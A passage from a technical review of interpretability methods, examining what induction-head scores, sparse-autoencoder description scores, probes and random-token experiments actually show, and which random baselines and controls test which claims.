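where L_50 and L_500 are the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, averaged over 10,000 texts. A larger value means that the model gains more from the additional context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads affected this difference more than disabling function-vector heads did, even with exclusion. The gap narrowed as models grew.

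Induction heads therefore matter on natural text, where names and phrases recur and a copying head can predict them. They contribute less to working out a task from a few examples.

This difference in measures cannot explain the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy directly. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that some of the heads in such studies also behaved like function-vector heads. That is possible, but if Llama-3-8B resembles the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top 1% of its heads by induction score would include only one or two of the strongest function-vector heads. The tasks are another likely reason, because the Foo-or-Bar prompts contain both possible answers and the letter patterns involve repetition. Repeating those tasks with exclusion would help distinguish these explanations.

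The same score on repeated random tokens can also correspond to different importance in models of the same depth, depending on how they acquired their layers. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a standard 36-layer model with one that started with few layers and duplicated them during training, and one that applied the same block of eight layers twice. Disabling heads ranked by their scores reduced few-shot performance and harmed the prediction of late tokens more in these two models than in the standard one. In the model that grew by duplication, most of the strong induction heads descended from heads that were already strong early in training.

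### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Few-shot accuracy combines many abilities, so it is an imprecise measure of what induction heads do on text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) compared tasks that a model can solve only by repeating exact tokens with tasks that depend on meaning.

Feucht and colleagues first placed one natural item, a name or phrase of several tokens, between two copies of the same shuffled tokens. They used shuffled text instead of uniform random tokens to avoid under-trained tokens. Suppose the item is "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before "w" should appear for the second time, an ordinary copying head would raise the probability of "w". The researchers instead looked for heads that raised the probability of "ax", the token after "w", at that point. Such a head may carry information about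 the whole word.

To find these heads, they took each head's output from the intact sequence and inserted it into a version whose first half contained unrelated tokens. A head scored high for concept copying if this raised the probability of "ax". For comparison, they also calculated a token-copying score, using only shuffled tokens and the probability of the very next token.

In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two scores were uncorrelated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. Token-copying heads attended to the next token to be copied, as induction heads do, while concept-copying heads tended to attend to the last token of the word, though some heads attended to both.

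Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words, followed by the start of a second list for the model to continue. The second list repeated the words, translated them or gave their synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, disabling each group of heads had these effects:

| Task | Token-copying heads disabled | Concept-copying heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
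| Repeat English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

The model could still repeat English words under both interventions because it can copy them token by token or through their meaning. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling token-copying heads had a less clear effect. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, so token-copying heads may help with meaning-based tasks for those words.

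After Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence, keeping most of the content but changing the word order and some of the words. When asked to repeat a short Python loop, Llama-3-8B rewrote it as a one-line expression with the same purpose.

These results make the fallback hypothesis less plausible as a general account of high-scoring heads. If most of these heads did sophisticated work on text and copied only when nothing else was possible, disabling them should have damaged tasks such as translation, but it mostly damaged exact copying. The hypothesis may still be right about particular heads, such as Olsson and colleagues' translating head, which a group average can hide.

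The results also show that a test using only random tokens can miss heads that matter for natural-language tasks. Concept-copying heads are important for translation, but a sequence of unrelated tokens contains no multi-token words for them to copy. Some of these heads have modest scores for attending to the next random token, up to 0.20 in Llama-2-7B, but a researcher who kept only the highest-scoring heads on random sequences would probably discard them.

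Concept-copying heads and function-vector heads are related but have different roles. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. Feucht and colleagues separated the roles by transferring head outputs between translation prompts. When they transferred concept-copying heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama-2-7B gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Transferring function-vector heads' outputs instead changed the answer's language but not its meaning.

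### Training a model without the incentive to copy

Yin and Steinhardt found evidence that copying may be necessary for other abilities to develop, which cannot be tested by disabling heads in a finished model. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, which then declined. They saw no head change in the other direction. They speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they also consider that these heads may combine several functions.

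Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the role of copying by changing how models are trained. Their method, Hapax, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the loss if that token has already followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. If "Barack Obama" appears twice, the model is not trained to predict the second "Obama".

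They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the Hapax model's loss, which suggests that a copying head could in principle predict nearly a third of the tokens in natural text.

By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's. The loss of training signal alone does not explain this. After 5,000 training steps, another model with the same number of exclusions at random positions repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

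Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 tasks in which the model has to generate the answer, such as naming a country's capital. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may also appear among the examples, and a model can copy it from there. They therefore ran a second version in which no example had the same answer as the new case. The table gives average accuracy.

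| Tasks | Normal model | Hapax model | Normal model, answer excluded | Hapax model, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

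In the standard version, the Hapax model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. With the answer excluded, it did better on 26 of 28. But on tasks that the model could solve by extracting the answer from the prompt, it did worse in all but one of the significant comparisons.

Hapax probably helps less than the 26 wins suggest. Its training rule removes the incentive to copy, but it also lets the model reduce its loss by avoiding earlier continuations, because at every position that still counts towards the loss, the correct token has *not* followed the current token before. Avoiding earlier continuations helps when none of the answers in the examples is correct, because it rules out wrong ones. On the sentence-level tasks, excluding the correct answer from the examples nearly doubled the Hapax model's accuracy, which is hard to explain otherwise.

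The linguistic tasks are better evidence that in-context learning persisted, because the Hapax model did well on them in both versions. Accuracy on translation was too low to add much evidence. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn to generate new answers from examples despite a large reduction in copying. It gives weaker support to the claim that suppressing copying improves this ability.

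The Hapax results also help explain Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gain from the 50th to the 500th token. During training, this gain rose suddenly in the normal model but got worse in the Hapax model. When Şahin and colleagues counted only cases in which copying could predict neither token, the sudden rise disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The rise therefore mainly reflects learning to copy and is weak evidence that a model has learned to infer tasks.

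### What a high score predicted

In the larger models, the induction score predicted well which heads matter for repeating exact tokens, and reasonably well which heads help predict later tokens in a long text. For few-shot tasks, it predicted importance mainly when the prompt contained the answer or the task involved repetition. It predicted importance poorly for translation, antonyms and other tasks that depend on meaning, except where a head also had a high function-vector or concept-copying score.

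Even for exact copying, a head's effect on the output needs to be measured alongside its prefix-matching score. Şahin and colleagues report on the experiment's project page (2026) that 12 of the normal model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 during training, compared with one in the Hapax model. Six of the Hapax model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the token that should come next in a repeated random sequence, as did two of the normal model's top ten. This fits the training rule, because a model must find earlier continuations to avoid them. Prefix matching may therefore have survived in the Hapax model because it helps prevent copying.

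Low and moderate scores need particular caution because some heads can score above chance without having learned to copy. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of one layer from a partly trained model into an untrained model. That layer contained previous-token heads, the first part of the induction circuit. The highest induction score among the untrained model's heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, more than four times the chance level of about 0.03 for their 25-token sequences. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest induction heads at the end of normal training, so part of a head's score may reflect its initial weights.

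## Controls that randomise weights, directions or labels instead

Besides the input, researchers can randomise a model's weights, the direction they read from its activations, or the labels they train a classifier to predict, each of which tests a different claim. Şahin and colleagues found that an attention head can have an above-chance induction score before any training, which researchers would miss if they tested only trained models on random tokens.

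| What researchers randomise | What stays fixed | What this destroys | What it means if the effect survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Trained weights | Grammar, topic and meaning | The effect does not depend on the content of text |
| Weights | Architecture and text | Everything the model learned in training | The effect does not depend on training |
| Direction | Trained weights and text | The choice of a particular neuron or learned direction | The chosen unit is not special in this respect |
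| Labels | Trained weights, text and type of classifier | The link between the labels and the property of interest | The classifier could reach its score even if the activations did not encode the property |

A method passes one of these controls if the effect falls to chance. Often the effect only shrinks, and then the conclusion depends on how much of it remains.

### Random weights

The best-known recent test of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to look for concepts in a model's activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have entries by giving them overlapping directions. An SAE tries to recover these directions. For an activation vector x, it computes

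z = f(W_enc · x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec.

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training brings x̂ close to x while only a few latents are active at a time. Researchers hope each latent will then correspond to one meaningful feature.

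An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of latents, so researchers use another language model to describe them. The model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short description. To test the description, researchers give it to a model along with new passages in which certain tokens are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

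In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters as the models processed ordinary web text, then scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. The table summarises the five conditions and the general pattern of results.

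| Condition | Layer weights | Token vectors | Description scores | What activates the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High | More varied tokens in later layers |
| Starting weights | Values before training | Values before training | Often similar to trained | One or a few tokens |
| Re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random in the same way | Often similar to trained | One or a few tokens |
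| Re-randomised except token vectors | Random, as above | Trained | Often similar to trained | One or a few tokens |
| Noise input | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Near chance | Many different tokens |

Heap and colleagues plot average scores and also list individual latents from the largest model. In layers 0 and 4, the four listed latents from the trained model scored between 0.84 and 0.99, while the four from the noise-input condition scored between 0.46 and 0.57. At that model size, the average-score curves for the three random-weight conditions overlapped the curve for the trained model.

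The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the models with their original starting weights did. Training changes the overall size of the weights, and re-randomising preserves that size while removing the learned pattern. As with frequency matching for random tokens, a null baseline that preserves more of the original's simple statistics is harder to distinguish from the original.

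#### Structure in untrained models

A given token always starts with the same vector, and each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so even an untrained transformer keeps information about the token through many random layers. An SAE latent can therefore detect a particular word. In a model with its starting weights, one latent responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". Such latents are easy to describe, and a correct description predicts their activity well.

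Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to work on random networks. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few active features plus noise, x = D · z + ε, where the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

W · x = (W · D) · z + W · ε.

A random linear map turns a sum of a few features into a sum of the same features with different directions. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network. An SAE could reconstruct the outputs with few active latents more easily than it could reconstruct pure noise, even when the network's inputs were themselves noise. Random networks may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it. It is not clear from these experiments which effect matters more in transformers.

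Random weights can also have structure that supports useful computation, so a random-weight baseline may score above zero. In a 2024 study, Zhong and Andreas trained only the token embeddings of otherwise random transformers, and the models still learned to perform some algorithmic tasks.

#### What the scores miss

Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens did separate the trained and random models. Entropy is low if a latent responds to one token and high if it responds to many. It rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to varied tokens and still had accurate descriptions. High entropy alone is not enough, because the noise-input latents also had it, yet no description predicted their activity well.

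Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) had reached a different result. Heap and colleagues report that its description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The two findings are compatible, because Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in their smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The SAEs grew with the models, though, so the larger number of latents could explain the narrowing. With more latents, each one can specialise in a single token, which makes it easier to describe.

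The experiment covers one family of models and one source of text, and one language model wrote the descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average description score is not enough evidence that an SAE has found learned features, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. The entropy results support their narrower conclusion because they show a difference between the models that the average score does not.

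### Random directions

A random-direction control keeps the trained model and the real text but changes which quantity researchers read from the activations. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) used this control to test a common way of interpreting neurons. BERT is an earlier transformer that produces representations of text. The study took the 768-entry vector that BERT's final layer produces at a marker before each sentence and treated each entry as a neuron.

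For each neuron, the researchers collected the ten sentences from a corpus that activated it most strongly. Two annotators judged whether the sentences had something in common. For comparison, the annotators also saw the ten sentences that scored highest along a random direction (a random weighted sum of all 768 entries) and sets of ten random sentences. They did not know which kind of set they were judging.

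The table gives the share of sets in which both annotators found a pattern. The 95% intervals were calculated for this report from the published counts, assuming the sets are independent.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets with a pattern | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 20 of 25 | 80% | 61% to 91% |
| Random direction | 27 of 33 | 82% | 66% to 91% |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 | 14% | 5% to 31% |

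The patterns are unlikely to come only from the annotators' imagination, since they appeared much less often in random sentences. But individual neurons did no better than random directions. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but it does not support the idea that neurons are especially meaningful units.

The descriptions also depended on the corpus. Among Quora questions, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the most activating sentences were about events on particular dates, and in novels they were about people taking objects out of pockets or bags. Across four corpora, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

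Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are often close together and have something in common. Different corpora occupy different regions of the space, so what the furthest sentences along the same direction have in common differs between corpora. A researcher who examined only one corpus could mistake a local cluster for the general meaning of a neuron.

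Some directions in BERT still track the use of particular words across corpora, even if their top ten sentences do not reveal it. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activity and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared. For 1.6% of neuron–token pairs, the token's frequency rose steadily with activity in all four corpora or fell steadily in all four. If the order of the groups were random and independent in each corpus, this would happen for only about one pair in 100 million.

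A random direction still sorts real sentences by activations that training produced, and it may also partly line up with several meaningful directions at once. The control therefore tests whether the chosen neuron stands out from random directions, not whether the model has learned anything.

#### SAEs with random parts

SAEs choose their directions by training, so they should have an advantage over random ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by restricting part of an SAE while training the rest. They used activations from two trained models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

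- A frozen decoder has random output directions that never change. The encoder still learns when to use each one.
- A frozen encoder has random input directions, so training can adjust the threshold at which a latent becomes active, but not the direction it responds to.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its output directions, but only while their cosine similarity with the random starting directions stays at 0.8 or more.

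The scores below are averages of three runs for one type of SAE in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activations. Concept classification is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent to predict a property of a text, such as its sentiment. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering its other attributes.

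| SAE | Explained variance | Concept classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Uninformative result | 0 | 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The editing score averages two parts, success in changing the target fact and success in leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing should fail the first and pass the second, scoring about 0.5. The frozen decoder keeps about 87% of the fully trained SAE's advantage over guessing in classification, but only about a quarter of its advantage over this 0.5 baseline in editing.

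Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, partly because they take the best baseline for each measure. The classification score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. In their statistical tests, which cover two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. Each condition had only three runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence of equality.

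The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound, because training can move every one of them a long way towards a useful direction. Let r be a random starting direction and t a useful direction at right angles to it. The vector 0.8r + 0.6t has length 1 and satisfies the limit, but its cosine similarity with t is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

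A stricter limit of 0.95 would still allow a similarity of 0.31 with t. Under that limit, the editing score fell only slightly, to 0.681, while the fully frozen decoder scored 0.554. A small learned component may therefore account for much of the editing performance.

In the other two layers, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. Because neither had much success, their similar scores do not show that random directions are as useful as learned ones.

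The description results are more troubling for standard evaluations. In layer 12 of Gemma, the soft-frozen SAE had a description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Even with a frozen encoder, roughly 30% of latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. These latents closely resemble Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions, since each measures activity along a random direction and applies a threshold. Their success rate may be lower because the test was harder. Korznikov and colleagues checked each description on passages with varying levels of activation, while the annotators for BERT saw only the ten passages with the strongest activation.

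Experiments on artificial data show more directly that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The features occurred independently, unlike those in language. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

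*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, points out that a description can fit a feature well even if the network doesn't use that feature. Strong claims about how the network computes require changing the feature and measuring the effect. The editing results suggest that these interventions need random baselines too.

### Random labels

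Another common method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from a model's activations. A probe's success at identifying nouns and verbs doesn't by itself show that the activations encode parts of speech, because the probe may have learned a list of words and their usual labels. The probe could do this even if the activations only identified each word and didn't group words by part of speech.

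John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For part-of-speech tagging, their control task works as follows:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might have tag 7 and "walk" tag 2.
2. Use the same tag every time that word appears, whatever its role in the sentence.
3. Train the same type of probe on these random tags and test it on new sentences.

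The language model cannot have learned the control task's random tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag belongs to each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe identifies 95% of real tags and 90% of random ones, while another identifies 93% and 60%. Their selectivities are 5 and 33 percentage points. The second probe gives better evidence about the activations because it is less able to memorise arbitrary labels.

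They found that popular probes had low selectivity on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. Selectivity could also change the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

The control task must give a word the same random tag every time it appears. If each occurrence had a new random tag, the probe could learn nothing that helped on new sentences, so almost any probe would do badly, including one that could memorise the whole vocabulary.

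#### Corrupted lists of properties

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) applied related controls to the properties of concepts. In psychological studies, people list properties of things such as dogs and chairs. Researchers can train a model to predict these lists from a language model's word vectors, and often take success as evidence that the vectors encode the properties.

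Abdelhalim and colleagues tried to predict three collections of properties (McRae, Buchanan and Binder) from BERT's input vectors. They compared the real properties with random noise and with a shuffled version that kept the number of properties and the range of values. They also predicted each set of properties from itself to find the highest score the method can reach. The McRae and Buchanan scores measure how well the top ten predictions match the listed properties, and the Binder score is a rank correlation.

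| Collection | Real properties | Highest possible | Shuffled properties | Highest possible when shuffled | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The shuffled scores are only a third to two-fifths as high as the real ones, although Abdelhalim and colleagues describe them as nearly the same. The table supports the more limited conclusion that part of the original score remains when words are no longer matched to their correct properties, but most of it is lost.

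The difference between shuffled properties and noise again shows how much the choice of null baseline matters. Shuffling keeps some of the statistical structure of the lists, which a predictor can exploit without any information about the concepts. For instance, if some properties remain more common than others, it can do fairly well by always predicting the common ones. Random noise removes this structure, so comparing the real score only with noise would exaggerate the evidence for meaning.

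In another test, they replaced only the category of each concept, such as "animal" for a dog, with a random one. The McRae score fell from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning, but the other properties were still correct, so we should expect only a small drop in the overall score. Scoring the category predictions separately would test the claim better.

### Passing one control and failing another

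In the experiment by Heap and colleagues, the method passed one control and failed another. Description scores fell from high values to about chance in the noise-input condition, but models with random weights often scored about as well as the trained one. A researcher who had run only the trained model and the noise-input condition might have concluded that the scores reflect what the model learned about language.

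Both results occur because the score requires a consistent link between the text and the activations. Giving a word a new random vector at every occurrence breaks that link, even in a trained model. Random weights preserve it because the same word still starts with the same vector each time.

The noise inputs were not random tokens. In a random-token sequence, "papers" would still have its usual vector, so a latent that detects this word could respond to it, and its description could remain accurate. Description scores might therefore fail a random-token control even though they pass the noise control. Heap and colleagues did not test this.

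An effect can also survive random input and still depend on training, as attention sinks do.

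## When a result on random tokens carries over to real text

Most researchers who use random tokens want to know how a model processes language, so they need an argument that their results carry over to real text.

Let f(x) be any quantity between 0 and 1 that a researcher can measure on a sequence x, such as the share of attention a head gives to one position. Write U for the uniform distribution over sequences of n tokens and T for the distribution of text. An experiment on random tokens estimates

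E_U[f] = Σ U(x) f(x),

while a claim about ordinary behaviour concerns

E_T[f] = Σ T(x) f(x).

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a method is meant to estimate its estimand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends stating it, because words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" can refer to different estimands in different papers. Here the two estimands are E_U[f], the average over uniform random sequences, and E_T[f], the average over real text. They can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions, ½ Σ |U(x) − T(x)|, which is almost 1, its maximum, because the distributions hardly overlap. Without a further assumption, we can therefore infer almost nothing about E_T[f] from E_U[f].

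### Two heads that random samples cannot tell apart

Let L be the set of typical 20-token texts. Suppose head A shows the behavior f measures on every sequence, so f_A(x) = 1 for all x, and head B shows it on every sequence except those in L.

On typical text, head A scores 1 and head B scores 0, but their averages on random tokens differ by only about 10^(−64), because a uniformly random sequence of GPT-2 tokens falls in L about once in 10^64 draws. Even with a billion random sequences, the chance of drawing one on which the heads differ is about 10^(−55).

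Head B could respond to a simple sign of natural language, such as a high share of common words, without storing a list of texts. The fallback hypothesis describes a head much like this. Repeated random sequences have the same problem, because text hardly ever contains them either.

The heads that Saanum and Schulz compared are a milder case in a real model. Some prefer the token that followed the latest occurrence of the current token, and others prefer the one that followed the first. A random sequence repeated once does not separate them, because each token usually has only one earlier successor. In real text, "the" may already have been followed by twenty different tokens, and the two kinds of head attend to different places.

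### An assumption that would close the gap

A result on random tokens carries over to real text if the measured quantity depends only on a feature of the sequence that the random inputs cover well. For example, massive activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so Sun and colleagues could cover all possible texts by testing every vocabulary entry there.

For copying, the natural assumption is that a head responds only to which positions hold the same token, whatever that token is. Its response f then satisfies f(π(x)) = f(x) for every permutation π of the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues describe copying heads in nearly this way.

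Researchers can test the assumption by replacing each distinct token in a passage with a random one, using the same replacement every time it occurs. "The nurse saw the patient" might become "plaster Bris unve plaster 417" (ignoring the capital letter). This preserves every repetition but removes the meaning. If a head's attention pattern changes, the assumption is false for that head.

Even if the assumption holds, the random inputs must contain the patterns of repetition found in text, which a sequence repeated once does not.

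### Why reweighting fails

In principle, a researcher could correct for the difference between the distributions by giving more weight to random sequences that resemble text:

E_T[f] = E_U[f(x) · T(x)/U(x)].

This identity is exact because a uniform draw can produce any sequence. But a typical 20-token text has a weight of about 10^64, while nearly every sequence a researcher draws has a weight close to zero. The estimate will therefore almost certainly be close to zero, whatever the value of f. Dividing by the total weight avoids this, but then the one or two sequences that look least unnatural determine the answer.

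Even correcting for token frequency alone is expensive. For a quantity that depends on a single token x, the weight is V · p(x), where p(x) is the token's frequency in text. A weighted sample is then worth about

1 / (V Σ p(x)²)

of an unweighted sample of the same size. Under Zipf's law with α = 1 and GPT-2's vocabulary, this is one part in 636. For two independent tokens it is one in 400,000, and for three it is one in 260 million.

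Computing the weights also requires an estimate of T(x), which would have to come from a language model. Sampling sequences from that model would be far more efficient, but the inputs would no longer be random tokens.

### What each kind of claim needs

Some claims do not require an average over text. The table sorts common claims by logical form, and "high" means clearly above chance.

| Claim | Form | If the effect appears on random tokens | If it does not appear |
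|---|---|---|---|
| The component can do this | f(x) is high for some x | Established | Open, because another input may trigger it |
| The effect needs no meaningful content | f(x) is high for inputs without meaning | Established for this kind of input | The effect needs something these inputs lack, which may not be meaning |
| It holds for all inputs | f(x) is high for every x | Open | Refuted |
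| It is typical on text | E_T[f] is high | Open without a further assumption | Open without a further assumption |
| It matters for a task | Disabling the component lowers performance on the task | Open, but a reason to test the component | Open |
| It is absent | f(x) is low for every x | Refuted | Open |

One clear case is enough to show that a component can do something. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 small copy on random tokens, so they can copy. This doesn't establish whether they copy on real text, which is a different set of inputs.

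Most heads in LLaMA3-8B have an attention sink on random tokens, so a sink does not require meaningful text. Meaning could still influence the sinks in an ordinary sentence, since an effect can have more than one sufficient cause.

Claims about a task require the most care. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes showing that a component is causally relevant from identifying its role. Disabling a head can show that it is relevant, but several accounts of its role may predict the same drop in performance.

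*some common confusion about induction heads* reports that heads 5.5, 6.9, 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small are all in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying on random tokens. Yet in the sentences about Mary and John, 9.6 and 9.9 are name movers, while 5.5 and 6.9 have the different role described earlier. The post's author treats a high score as a starting point for studying a head, which fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that many high-scoring heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy.

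### Finding the cause of a gap

Random tokens and real text differ in token frequency, tokenisation and repetition as well as in meaning, so any of these could explain why a measurement differs between them. Testing each possible cause requires a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequency | Replace each distinct token in a passage with a random one, drawn either uniformly or by corpus frequency | The pattern of repetition |
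| Tokenisation | Split the same text into its normal tokens or into different ones | The text and its meaning |
| Repetition | Use random sequences with and without the repeats found in a passage | Absence of meaning |
| Word order, and the meaning that depends on it | Leave a passage alone or shuffle its whole words | The words and how often each occurs |

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the gap between random and real text can depart from the usual expectation. They asked eight open-weight models simple questions about strings of letters, such as how many characters a string has or whether it reads the same backwards. In five of the six tasks, each English word had a counterpart of the same length with letters drawn uniformly from a to z. Some models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, which gave 11 configurations, and each task came with zero, one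 or four worked examples.

Of 197 comparisons between English and random strings, 25 showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those 25. Given four examples, Qwen3.5-9B counted the characters correctly in 97.0% of random strings and 79.0% of English words.

Larni and colleagues attribute this pattern to tokenisation. English words averaged 3.169 characters per token and random strings 1.892, so a model receives random strings in smaller pieces, which should make individual letters easier to count. One model, Gemma4-31B, received "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared" and counted 11 characters instead of 10.

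The explanation is plausible, but the evidence does not isolate the effect of tokenisation. Without reasoning mode, accuracy at counting characters in English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Words with more tokens are usually longer, so length could cause much of this fall. Hidden letters alone cannot explain it, because accuracy was highest for one-token words, even though a word such as "terminal" hides all eight letters in one token.

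Random strings also remained easier than English words with the same number of tokens, so token count does not explain the whole gap, although the random strings were probably shorter. A cleaner test would match both length and token count, or give the model English words one letter at a time.

These strings were random letters, so the figures do not apply directly to random tokens. But the experiment shows that a result can be much stronger on random input than on real text for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

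### The same weights process every input

Defenders of random-token tests can reply that a model uses the same weights for every input, so its responses to random tokens and to real text are facts about the same model.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept a version of this reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They studied methods that explain a classifier's decision by removing words and measuring how much its confidence drops. They argue that, for a given trained model, the reason for the drop is unambiguous because only the input changed.

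Their objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but training does not directly determine how a model responds to inputs unlike any it has seen. The response may therefore depend on the random seed or on design choices. For example, suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and a researcher explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The explanation then depends on the model's prediction for the mask token, which it never learned from the classification data.

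This suggests testing random-token results by repeating them on models trained from different random seeds. Induction heads appear so consistently across models that copying in general is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. But which heads become induction heads may be partly accidental, since Şahin and colleagues found that initial weights affect a head's later score.

Hase and colleagues propose training classifiers on inputs with words removed as well as on intact ones. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets but raised accuracy on the altered inputs by up to 22.9 points. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it also lowered one explanation score, which measures how much the model's confidence depends on the selected words, from 55.8 to 31.6. Much of the original score may therefore have come from how unusual the altered inputs were.

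The remedy is hard to apply to random tokens. A language model trained on them would be a different model, and it could learn a separate response that reveals nothing about text. *RORA* (2024), which evaluates written explanations, reports a related problem with masking. In English, negation attaches to an auxiliary verb, so a masked word before the main verb can reveal that the original sentence contained a "not". In pilot experiments, models learned to use such clues.

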